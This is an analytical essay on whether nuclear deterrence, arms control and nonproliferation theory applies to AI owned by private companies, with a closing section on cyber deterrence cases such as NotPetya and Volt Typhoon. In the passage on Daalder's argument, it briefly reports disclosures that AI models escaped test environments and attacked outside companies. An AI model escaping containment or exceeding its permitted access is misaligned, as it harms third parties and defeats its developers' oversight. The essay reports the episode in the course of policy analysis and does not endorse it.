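# Does nuclear-era deterrence and arms control theory apply to privately developed AI?

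## What do deterrence and arms control theory assume about who owns the weapons?

Deterrence theory and arms control theory are both about how hostile states can avoid fighting each other. Economists, political scientists and military analysts in the United States developed most of both between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind. Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by persuading it that the consequences would be too harmful or success too unlikely. Arms control means cooperation between potential enemies to reduce the risk, damage or cost of war. Nonproliferation, a related idea, is the effort to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders.

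Deterrence and arms control theorists wrote about weapons that governments owned. Contractors built many of them, but no contractor could order a launch or sign a treaty. The most capable AI models, by contrast, belong to a handful of frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached and sell office workers, programmers and, in some cases, armed forces access to them. Some writers on strategy have nevertheless applied nuclear vocabulary to AI, most visibly in the proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter a state's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. How well that vocabulary fits depends on what the older theory assumed about ownership.

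### Deterrence

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens to retaliate against whoever commits the act. The American threat to answer a Soviet nuclear attack in kind was deterrence by punishment, because carrying it out would have hurt the Soviet Union without saving any American cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. NATO, the Western military alliance, stationed ground forces in West Germany so that the Soviet Union could not count on winning quickly if it invaded, even though the Soviet side had far more troops.

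Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares the two with a formula from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to hold when the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the aggressor's costs, R the damage it expects to suffer from retaliation and B what it gains from the attack. The condition can be rearranged as p > B / (B + C + R). If the aggressor would lose ten times what it gains, any chance of retaliation above one in eleven is enough to deter it. If its losses would only equal its gains, the chance has to be better than even. Punishment combines a very large R with a doubtful p, because a government may hold back from retaliating if it expects the same in return. Denial has a smaller R and a p close to 1. Yamashita treats the formula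 as "a model of sorts", and nobody can measure its terms, but it shows where a deterrent can fail.

Many commentators in the 1950s supposed that owning a few hydrogen bombs settled the matter. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that a deterrent has to be able to strike second, after absorbing an attack. One journalist had claimed that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each bomber's chance of surviving was about one in a million. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must

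- run safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get through the defences there;
- destroy its targets.

Polaris, a missile carried by submarines hidden at sea, became the best-known answer to the second hurdle. Wohlstetter expected it to be an important part of the force but warned against thinking it would solve the whole problem.

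A force that can survive an attack deters only if the opponent expects its owner to use it. The Berlin crisis of 1961 strained that credibility, because West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, with much larger communist forces all around it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, sent President Kennedy a memo on the problem, which *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) examines in detail. Schelling assumed that Moscow would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war over one city. He proposed that any nuclear use should aim to raise the risk that both sides felt, with the target "incidental to the message". Paul Nitze, who served in the Pentagon, objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans six with twelve, until one side launched a full first strike to gain the advantage. Gavin understandably finds the memo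 unsettling. It also shows that nuclear theory was never one consistent doctrine, because in the same years Schelling was writing both about how to calm the rivalry and about how to exploit its dangers.

Words alone add little credibility because a bluffer can say them too. A costly signal is an act that conveys intent because an actor without that intent would lose too much by imitating it. Kennedy sent one on 25 July 1961, when he asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending and for authority to call up reservists. He would have had little reason to pay for more soldiers if he meant to give up Berlin.

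Berlin was also a case of extended deterrence, a state's threat to respond to attacks on someone or something other than its own territory and forces. Once Soviet weapons could reach the American mainland, Western Europeans had reason to ask whether Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. Yamashita describes the resulting fears of abandonment, in which the Americans would hold back their nuclear forces, and entrapment, in which they would fight a nuclear war confined to Europe. The United States tried to make its promise more credible by placing troops near the border as a tripwire. An invader would have had to kill Americans at the outset, which made it harder for Washington to stay out of the war.

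Deterrence requires a promise as well as a threat. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws from Schelling the point that the opponent must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies. An opponent that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

### Arms control and nonproliferation

Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon reprinted it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), alongside several competing definitions from the same period that are now largely forgotten. Schelling and Halperin called arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy" because enemies share interests in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting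 the violence if war comes.

Schelling and Halperin saw room for the superpowers to cooperate in military policy, an idea that was stranger then than it seems now. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most people at the time saw military policy as the area of sharpest conflict between the two countries. Schelling and Halperin worried most about a war started out of fear. If striking first brings a large advantage, and each side suspects that the other may strike, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack. The remedy was for both sides to have forces that could survive an attack, which meant that both populations stayed exposed. This reasoning lay behind the 1972 agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and strategic weapons.

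Two features of the definition matter for companies. First, arms control does not have to mean fewer weapons. Schelling allowed in *The Future of Arms Control*, also from 1961, that the level of armament might not fall. Second, arms control does not require a treaty. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz 2009) also counts unilateral and unwritten steps, such as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts without negotiating a text. Counting such steps leaves more room for actors that cannot sign treaties, though the examples in this literature are still all governments.

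The central treaty on nonproliferation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise not to pass them to anyone. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A state without nuclear weapons makes its promise for all peaceful nuclear activity on its territory, including reactors run by private companies, which are not themselves parties to the treaty.

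### One actor in five roles

Larsen and Wirtz define arms control as "any agreement among states" to regulate military capability. Hedley Bull, a founder of the field, wrote of cooperation between "antagonistic pairs of states". According to Jervis, the classic theory takes states as the main actors and treats the two sides as interchangeable. This wording implies that a single actor owns the weapon, decides on its use, speaks for it, suffers the retaliation and can sign agreements about it.

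Each piece of the theory depends on at least one of these roles. Wohlstetter's hurdles assume an owner that chooses where to base its forces and how to protect them, and his third hurdle, making and communicating the decision, assumes a single chain of command. In George's formula, p stands for the will of one defender. If a second actor has to go along, p becomes the probability that the government gives the order multiplied by the probability that the other actor then carries it out. If each probability is one half, p is one quarter. Costly signals require the same actor to do the spending and hold the intentions being signaled. Punishment works only if C and R fall on whoever makes the choice, or on someone whose losses that person minds. A promise to limit weapons means little if the party making it does not control them.

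Real states never fully matched this picture. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Jervis recounts, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes. The theory could account for this, because Schelling had written of "the threat that leaves something to chance", the risk of events slipping out of control, which puts pressure on both sides. But the officer was Moscow's subordinate and fired Moscow's missile, so Moscow could discipline him and had to answer for what he did. A company is not subordinate to its government in the same way, since it has shareholders, foreign customers and a right to take that government to court.

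Extended deterrence had already split two of the roles. Washington would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, and West Germans would have been among the first to suffer for it. The alliance maintained that arrangement for forty years, despite constant argument over whether anyone believed the threat. Dividing the roles therefore makes deterrence harder to sustain, but not impossible.

### Who owns frontier AI

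Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. He puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion the federal government spent on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison somewhat overstates the private lead, because it leaves out military and intelligence budgets and compares investment of every kind with research and development alone. Even a large correction would leave companies well ahead. Segal also cites researchers at OpenAI, who are not a neutral source, as writing in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Governments provided most of the money for nuclear physics, space flight and the internet.

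Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has one owner, a frontier model in operation depends on property belonging to several owners in more than one country. The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the data centres where developers train and run their models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips in those data centres, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Google develops models, provides cloud services and designs chips, while Anthropic rents much of what it needs from other companies.

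The AI that private firms own is also not exactly a weapon. Lonergan follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that makes other things work. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and most customers use it for civilian purposes. She concludes that deterrence will depend on private firms, whether as its instrument or its object, and that their interests may differ from those of the governments involved.

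The difficulty affects the two leading AI powers unequally. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China about 15 per cent, by Segal's figures. He sees little doubt that the Communist Party controls China's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from the state's, but he finds no settled balance between firms and government in the United States. If he is right, the classic theory's assumption that the two sides are interchangeable does not hold, and a bargain that assumes a single actor on each side will fit China better than the United States.

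Opinions differ on whether the theory still applies when companies own the technology. One view is that states still command, because a government can regulate, requisition or seize what any company on its territory owns. The other is that firms now make decisions that the theory assigns to states, such as what to build, whom to supply and which uses to refuse. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, gives some support to both views. The company disputed how the military could use its model, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, July 2026) takes a position between the two. In it, the organisers of a new initiative list AI firms alongside governments among those who must shape the technology jointly.

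| What the theory assumes of one actor | How nuclear-armed states met it | How private ownership may break it |
|---|---|---|
| It owns the weapon | Governments bought, based and guarded their nuclear forces | Weights, data centres and chips belong to different companies, and the same model serves civilian customers |
| It decides on use | Orders ran from the head of government down to the launch crew | A company can refuse a use, restrict it or withdraw the service, and can release a model on its own decision |
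| It speaks for the weapon | Threats and reassurances came from the government | Rivals also hear the company, whose statements may contradict the government's or serve to attract investors |
| It suffers the retaliation | A state that struck first exposed its own people and forces | The blow may land on a company, its customers or the country that hosts its data centre, while someone else made the choice |
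| It can sign for the weapon | Governments signed treaties and controlled the forces that they limited | A government can sign, but the company holds the systems to be limited and most of the evidence of compliance |

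## What part did private companies play in nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Governments have owned every nuclear weapon, but private companies built and ran much of the industry that made them. The common contrast between public nuclear weapons and private AI is therefore only partly right about the weapons. The United States is the best place to test this contrast, because it relied on companies more than the other early nuclear powers did, and because Congress rewrote the rules on private ownership in 1946, 1954 and 1964.

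### The wartime contractors

The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, but contractors employed most of its workers. DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and operated the plant at Hanford in Washington State that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, subsidiaries of Union Carbide and Eastman Kodak ran the two largest uranium enrichment plants. Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, operated under a contract with the University of California.

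A private company also held some of the world's best uranium ore before the Army did. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian mining firm Union Minière, shipped more than 1,000 tons of it from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. The Army bought the ore two years later.

DuPont took the Hanford job reluctantly. Senators had accused it in the 1930s of profiteering from the First World War, so it asked for only its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also had the government cover it against liability. In 1946 it left, and General Electric took over. DuPont's consent mattered much less once the plant existed, because the government owned the reactors, the land and the plutonium and needed only a competent replacement. By contrast, a government that fell out with a frontier AI developer could not hire another firm to run the same model unless it first obtained the weights.

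### From monopoly to private fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the wartime arrangement permanent. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to be the sole owner of the country's fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of almost every plant able to produce it. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons. Information about bombs and their materials counted as secret from the moment someone thought of it, even in a private laboratory. But the Act let the Commission hire companies to run its plants, and contractors continued to operate Hanford and Oak Ridge.

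In the same year the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department, proposed similar public ownership worldwide, with an international authority owning every dangerous nuclear plant. Three of its five main authors were company executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell telephone company. The five doubted that inspectors could police such plants in national hands, because lawful and unlawful work look much the same until a late stage. International ownership would make cheating visible, because the existence of any other such plant would prove a violation.

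Congress began to loosen the government's monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own and operate reactors under licence. American companies wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower had just announced Atoms for Peace, his plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to turn it into weapons. The Commission still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies. Utilities hesitated because insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a major accident. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the total.

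In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel as well, and it required leases of fuel for power reactors to end by 1973. The government kept enriching uranium until 1998, when it sold its enrichment business to private shareholders. Western Europe combined public and private ownership of enrichment much earlier. German utilities hold a stake in Urenco, which has enriched uranium since the 1970s. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch supplier to Pakistan.

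The federal government gave up ownership but kept extensive powers over the new owners. A company needed a licence to build a reactor, run it, hold its fuel or export it. Under the 1954 Act, if Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order a plant to operate, with compensation for the owner. It was also a crime for a private company to make or possess an atomic weapon on its own account.

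### How inspectors reach a private reactor

Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, not companies, inspectors gain access to a private reactor through its government. Kansai Electric is a shareholder-owned Japanese utility with several reactors. Japanese law requires it to measure its nuclear material, keep records and report changes. The government combines these figures with those from other sites and sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors then visit the plant, count fuel assemblies, compare the count with the company's records, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

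Some plants handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, so inspectors have no items to count. They calculate a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and measures 1,048 kg at the end, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors must decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. For plutonium, the IAEA's benchmark is 8 kg, roughly the amount a country might need for a first bomb. The Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, whose main shareholders are utilities, is designed to produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A one per cent measurement error there would come to 80 kg, ten times the benchmark. At that scale, accounting alone cannot establish whether plutonium is missing, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors constantly on site.

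When the figures for nuclear material do not add up, the government has to explain the discrepancy. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine a utility. The arrangement therefore depends on a government with real power over the operator, and on material that can be weighed.

The role of private companies in nuclear power depends little on who legally owns the nuclear material. Few people outside the industry have noticed that, in the European Union, the Euratom treaty makes the European Atomic Energy Community the formal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, but gives companies that lawfully hold the material an unlimited right to use it.

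### Who owns, who operates, who commands

The US government has thus treated ownership, operation and command separately. It had companies run its nuclear weapons plants during the Second World War and has never fully taken that work back. A Honeywell subsidiary, for example, has run Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, since 2017. The government later let companies own reactors and nuclear fuel, but it has never let a company own a nuclear weapon or share the authority to decide whether to use one.

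| | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | The federal government | The armed forces; contractors run the laboratories and factories | The president |
| American power reactors and fuel | Mostly companies, since 1954 for reactors and 1964 for fuel | Utilities with a licence | The utility, within the terms of its licence |
| Frontier AI models | The developer | The developer, often on a cloud company's machines | The developer decides on release and terms; customers decide on each use |

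Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds a similarity that other writers on the analogy have neglected, which is that one person can make the final decision. The American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Each frontier developer, she writes, is also headed by a single person, who decides whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the analogy helps to the extent that it draws attention to how few people hold so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed bills to stop a president from deciding alone to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

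Gibbons also notes a limit to the comparison. A launch kills directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. This difference matters more for deterrence than the number of people who decide. A threat works only if somebody can carry it out or hold it back, and a president who decides against a launch still has the weapons under guard. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer withhold them, but one that keeps the weights and sells access can still cut off a customer. It therefore retains something like command, though without an electorate or a military chain of command behind it.

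Gibbons notes that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke in February 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". Many companies worked on the original Manhattan Project, but the government owned what they made, so a programme that paid today's developers and let them keep their models would resemble it mainly in its budget.

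### The dispute over the analogy

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, takes the nuclear record as a reason for states to own the most powerful AI systems, whereas others think private ownership makes that record irrelevant. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared these systems to weaponisable nuclear material, and asks why governments leave them in private hands if the people building them believe that. Daalder thinks companies racing each other cannot be expected to restrain themselves, and that some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to market competition. He raises the idea of the European Union buying Anthropic.

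Private companies have helped to build nuclear weapons since 1942, though they may not own or sell them. Daalder therefore overstates the precedent when he writes that companies may not "build, own, or sell" these weapons. The error does little harm to his case, since he wants roughly this mix of state ownership and private work. His case is weakened more by his other examples, which are the inspection and licensing of civilian nuclear technology and the years of trials that a drug must pass before sale. Companies own most American reactors and nearly all new drugs, so these examples support strict licensing of AI, not public ownership.

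Daalder also takes the testimony of AI executives largely at face value. The executives know the technology well, but they have investors to impress, and a company can gain when people believe its product is immensely powerful. He has better evidence in Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies. Those incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems, but not that the damage would be on a nuclear scale.

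Two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 (cited here from Minval Politika's Russian translation) that the nuclear analogy credits nuclear governance with successes that remain in doubt. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb and did. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Governments were in charge in all of these cases, so public ownership of AI would not guarantee restraint either.

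The two experts then list reasons AI is harder to govern. Inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while companies with strong commercial incentives build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. The public has not seen an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which would turn abstract fear into lasting political pressure. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the article, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

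Scholars already knew much of this criticism. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or theory for lessons about AI. She sorted them into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. These works repeatedly cite the dominant role of private industry in AI as a difference from the early nuclear age. Hatz also lists it among the objections of critics such as Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*.

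Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows which policies failed, and makes it possible to discuss drastic proposals because governments once took similar ones seriously. The Baruch Plan, the version of the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals that the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, is an example of both a failed policy and a drastic proposal that governments took seriously. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused the plan because it saw a scheme to lock in American dominance. This is more convincing than Daalder's explanation that the plan failed because it asked the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage, since that country had proposed the plan.

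Her defence is sensible but a little too accommodating. If the analogy gets credit both when a policy transfers to AI and when we learn that one will not, it is hard to see what would count against it. Her selection also favours her result, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The works on domestic safety are more relevant to the question of ownership. They draw on the regulation and liability rules of nuclear power, an industry with private owners, and Hatz finds them fairly optimistic. Private ownership is a strong objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but hardly an objection to comparing it with nuclear power.

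### Ownership or technology?

Some of the differences between AI and the nuclear case come from private ownership and would disappear if governments bought every frontier developer. Officials would then decide which models to release and to whom, and they would face pressure to beat foreign rivals instead of commercial ones.

Models would still be just as easy to copy. Comparing receipts and shipments can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but it would not reveal that weights had been copied, because the original stays in place. Government ownership did not keep even the bomb's design secret. Hatz cites a study by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, from which he concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos.

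In nuclear power, by contrast, companies owned the technology and controls mostly worked. Inspectors could do their work because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and measurable. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, which only a few firms make and which regulators could use licences to track from owner to owner. But Hatz, citing work on the governance of computing power, reports that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that the release of trained weights, which has no nuclear equivalent, could undermine controls on hardware.

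AI's general usefulness is also a fact about the technology, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives it as the main reason to reject the nuclear model. It also helps to explain why private companies own AI. The only lawful customer for a nuclear bomb is the government of a country that has it, so no company could build a consumer business on bombs. Once it looked possible to sell electricity from reactors, companies wanted to own them, and Congress changed the law to let them. AI had a mass market almost from the start.

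A government can pass a law to change who owns a technology or what duties its owners have, but it cannot make software countable that way. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, domestic governance is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. The nuclear record supports them, because the IAEA's inspections of Kansai Electric depend on what Japanese law requires of the company. But the US Congress had an easier start with nuclear technology, because the government already owned the plants and the material in 1946 and decided over the next eighteen years how much of them to give up. Companies already own the AI models, so a government that wanted similar control would have to take it from them.

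## What does cyber deterrence show about defending infrastructure that companies own?

Cyber conflict is the closest precedent for privately developed AI. States attack one another through computer networks, and companies own most of those networks, along with many of the pipelines, power grids and hospitals that depend on them. To protect this infrastructure, a government has to rely on owners it does not command.

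Scholars and officials have argued for years over whether deterrence can work in these conditions. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake wrote in 2010 that deterrence was probably the concept from nuclear strategy that transferred least well to cyber war. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that the nuclear comparison set the wrong standard because nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention. He compared deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, which governments try to reduce but don't expect to end.

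### Four ways to discourage an attack

Nye listed four mechanisms of deterrence: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. A government can punish a cyberattack with sanctions, criminal charges or military force, but it first has to know who was behind the attack. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but in 2015 the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang instead. Identifying the culprit is a factual question, separate from the legal question of when a state is responsible for a private hacker's actions. Nye thought governments could often learn enough about who was behind an attack to deter others, partly because attackers never know how good the other side's investigators are.

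Companies affect punishment too. Security firms publish their own findings about who carried out an attack, which spares governments from revealing intelligence sources. But some victims would rather not see anyone punished. After the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015, President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for commercial gain. Nye counted this as progress, though he noted that some American corporations feared reprisals and found it cheaper to put up with the theft.

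Denial works even when nobody can identify the attacker. Software updates, access controls and backups make an attack harder or less damaging. They stop most unskilled attackers, but Nye expected a major intelligence agency to get through most defences.

Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, because the two economies depend on each other. If China blacked out American cities, it would damage its own trade, whereas North Korea has much less to lose. Companies create most of these ties through ordinary trade and investment, so they contribute to this kind of deterrence without intending to.

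Norms are shared expectations, and an attacker that violates them loses reputation. Nye doubted that states could ban cyber weapons as they had banned chemical ones, because a weapon may differ from a legitimate tool by a single line of code and no inspector could prove that a country had no stockpile. He preferred to put certain targets off limits. The United States had proposed that no state should intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and a United Nations expert group took a similar approach in 2015.

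Of the four ways to deter an attack, denial depends most on what companies spend. Nye observed that poor security often costs the country more than it costs the company responsible. Suppose a utility faces a one in ten chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million and the rest of the country $90 million. An upgrade that removed the risk would save the utility an average of $1 million a year and the country as a whole $10 million. If the upgrade costs $3 million a year, the utility has no commercial reason to buy it, even though the benefit to the country exceeds the price.

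More generally, suppose a measure lowers the yearly chance of an attack by q, and an attack would cost the company F and everyone else S. The company will pay up to qF a year for the measure, but it is worth up to q(F + S) a year to the country as a whole. A government can close the gap with rules, subsidies or liability. Nye also hoped that insurers would help by charging more to companies with bad security, if the law made companies report attacks accurately.

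### Sony Pictures and Merck

In November 2014 North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures, wiped its computers and published its private emails. They wanted to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. After the hackers threatened cinemas, the large American chains refused to show the film and Sony cancelled its release. President Obama called the cancellation a mistake, and Sony then released the film online and in independent cinemas. A film studio therefore made the first decision about whether to give in to a foreign government, and the president could only criticise it.

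The government decided how to retaliate, naming North Korea as the attacker in December and imposing sanctions in January. According to Nye, officials at first held back their evidence, and many technical experts doubted them until a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks. The leak also exposed an intelligence source. Sony expected to spend about $35 million on investigation and repairs that financial year. In April 2015 Obama created a sanctions programme specifically for cyberattacks, which later presidents could use to punish attackers.

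The NotPetya attack did far more damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. Ukraine was the main target, but the software spread to foreign companies that did business there, including Merck, an American drugmaker. It reached 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to a later court opinion cited by PropertyCasualty360 (2023). In total, it hit more than 40,000 of the company's machines. No government could have stepped in that fast, so the outcome depended on how Merck and its suppliers had set up their systems beforehand.

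The United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack in February 2018 and announced sanctions a month later. By then Merck was in dispute with its insurers over a loss that it put at about $1.4 billion. It had property policies from 26 insurers, and most of them cited a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court sided with Merck. Carrier Management (2023) reports that an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2023 because it read the clause as requiring military action. Eight insurers were still fighting the claim then, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Merck settled with the last of them in January 2024.

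The ruling changed who pays for attacks by states, although it only interpreted an insurance contract and decided nothing about international law. The law firm K&L Gates (2023) noted that attention had turned to insurers' plans to rewrite their exclusions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had already told its members that their cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to impair a country's ability to function. These exclusions make it less likely that insurance will improve security, as Nye hoped. The attacks that do the most harm to people outside the company are becoming the hardest to insure, so premiums will give companies little reason to spend more on defending against them.

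### Colonial Pipeline and Volt Typhoon

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal gang that probably operated from Russia, entered the company's business network with a stolen password for an old account that did not require a second proof of identity. Investigators found no sign that the gang had reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut the line for five days as a precaution, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

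Colonial's chief executive decided to pay a ransom of about $4.4 million. The federal government relaxed its rules for fuel trucks, and the FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million. The larger costs fell on drivers, airlines and other customers, as in the example of the utility. But that example does not explain all bad security. Some of it is carelessness, since a second login check would have been cheap even for Colonial.

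Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines. It responded within three weeks by ordering the owners of important pipelines to report attacks, and in July it required specific protections.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers, which Microsoft and five allied governments exposed in May 2023. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. The group mostly used administrative tools already on the networks, so it was hard to notice. One known victim, the town-owned electricity and water utility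 in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion from the FBI.

Nobody has reported that Volt Typhoon caused a blackout or cut off water. The known costs come from finding and removing the intruders, and no reliable total exists. The owners had to do most of that work. The FBI got court permission to delete the group's software from hundreds of privately owned routers that the hackers were using to hide their traffic. Most were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates.

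The federal government found it harder to impose new cybersecurity requirements on water utilities than on pipelines. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October.

Volt Typhoon also exposed a gap in the norm the United States had proposed. The norm forbids damaging infrastructure, but a hacker who waits inside a network has not yet damaged anything. Nye had wondered whether earlier Russian and Chinese intruders in the power grid meant to be discovered, as a warning. Volt Typhoon probably did not, since it stayed hidden for five years. But now that the intrusions are public, an American president considering a war with China has to allow for blackouts at home.

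### Does deterrence fit cyberspace at all?

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) argued that the United States was wrong to choose deterrence as its strategy for cyberspace. Deterrence tries to keep opponents apart by threatening force, but connected networks keep them in constant contact, according to a summary of the argument in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017). Skilled attackers can also hide their identities and gain a strategic advantage from operations that fall short of an armed attack, so a threat to retaliate for an armed attack does not stop them.

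Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted the United States to operate continuously in cyberspace and take the initiative, instead of holding back and threatening to respond. Supporters call this approach persistent engagement. According to Miller and Pollard's *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), it was by then a central element of strategy at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

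Nye replied in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that the choice between deterrence and offensive cyber operations was a "false dichotomy", because such operations make attacks more burdensome for the attacker, which is one way to deter. American officials had said that their offensive operations stopped Russia from disrupting the 2018 congressional elections. Nye also warned that entering a rival's networks could lead to escalation, and he wanted governments to communicate openly about their limits instead of leaving rivals to infer them.

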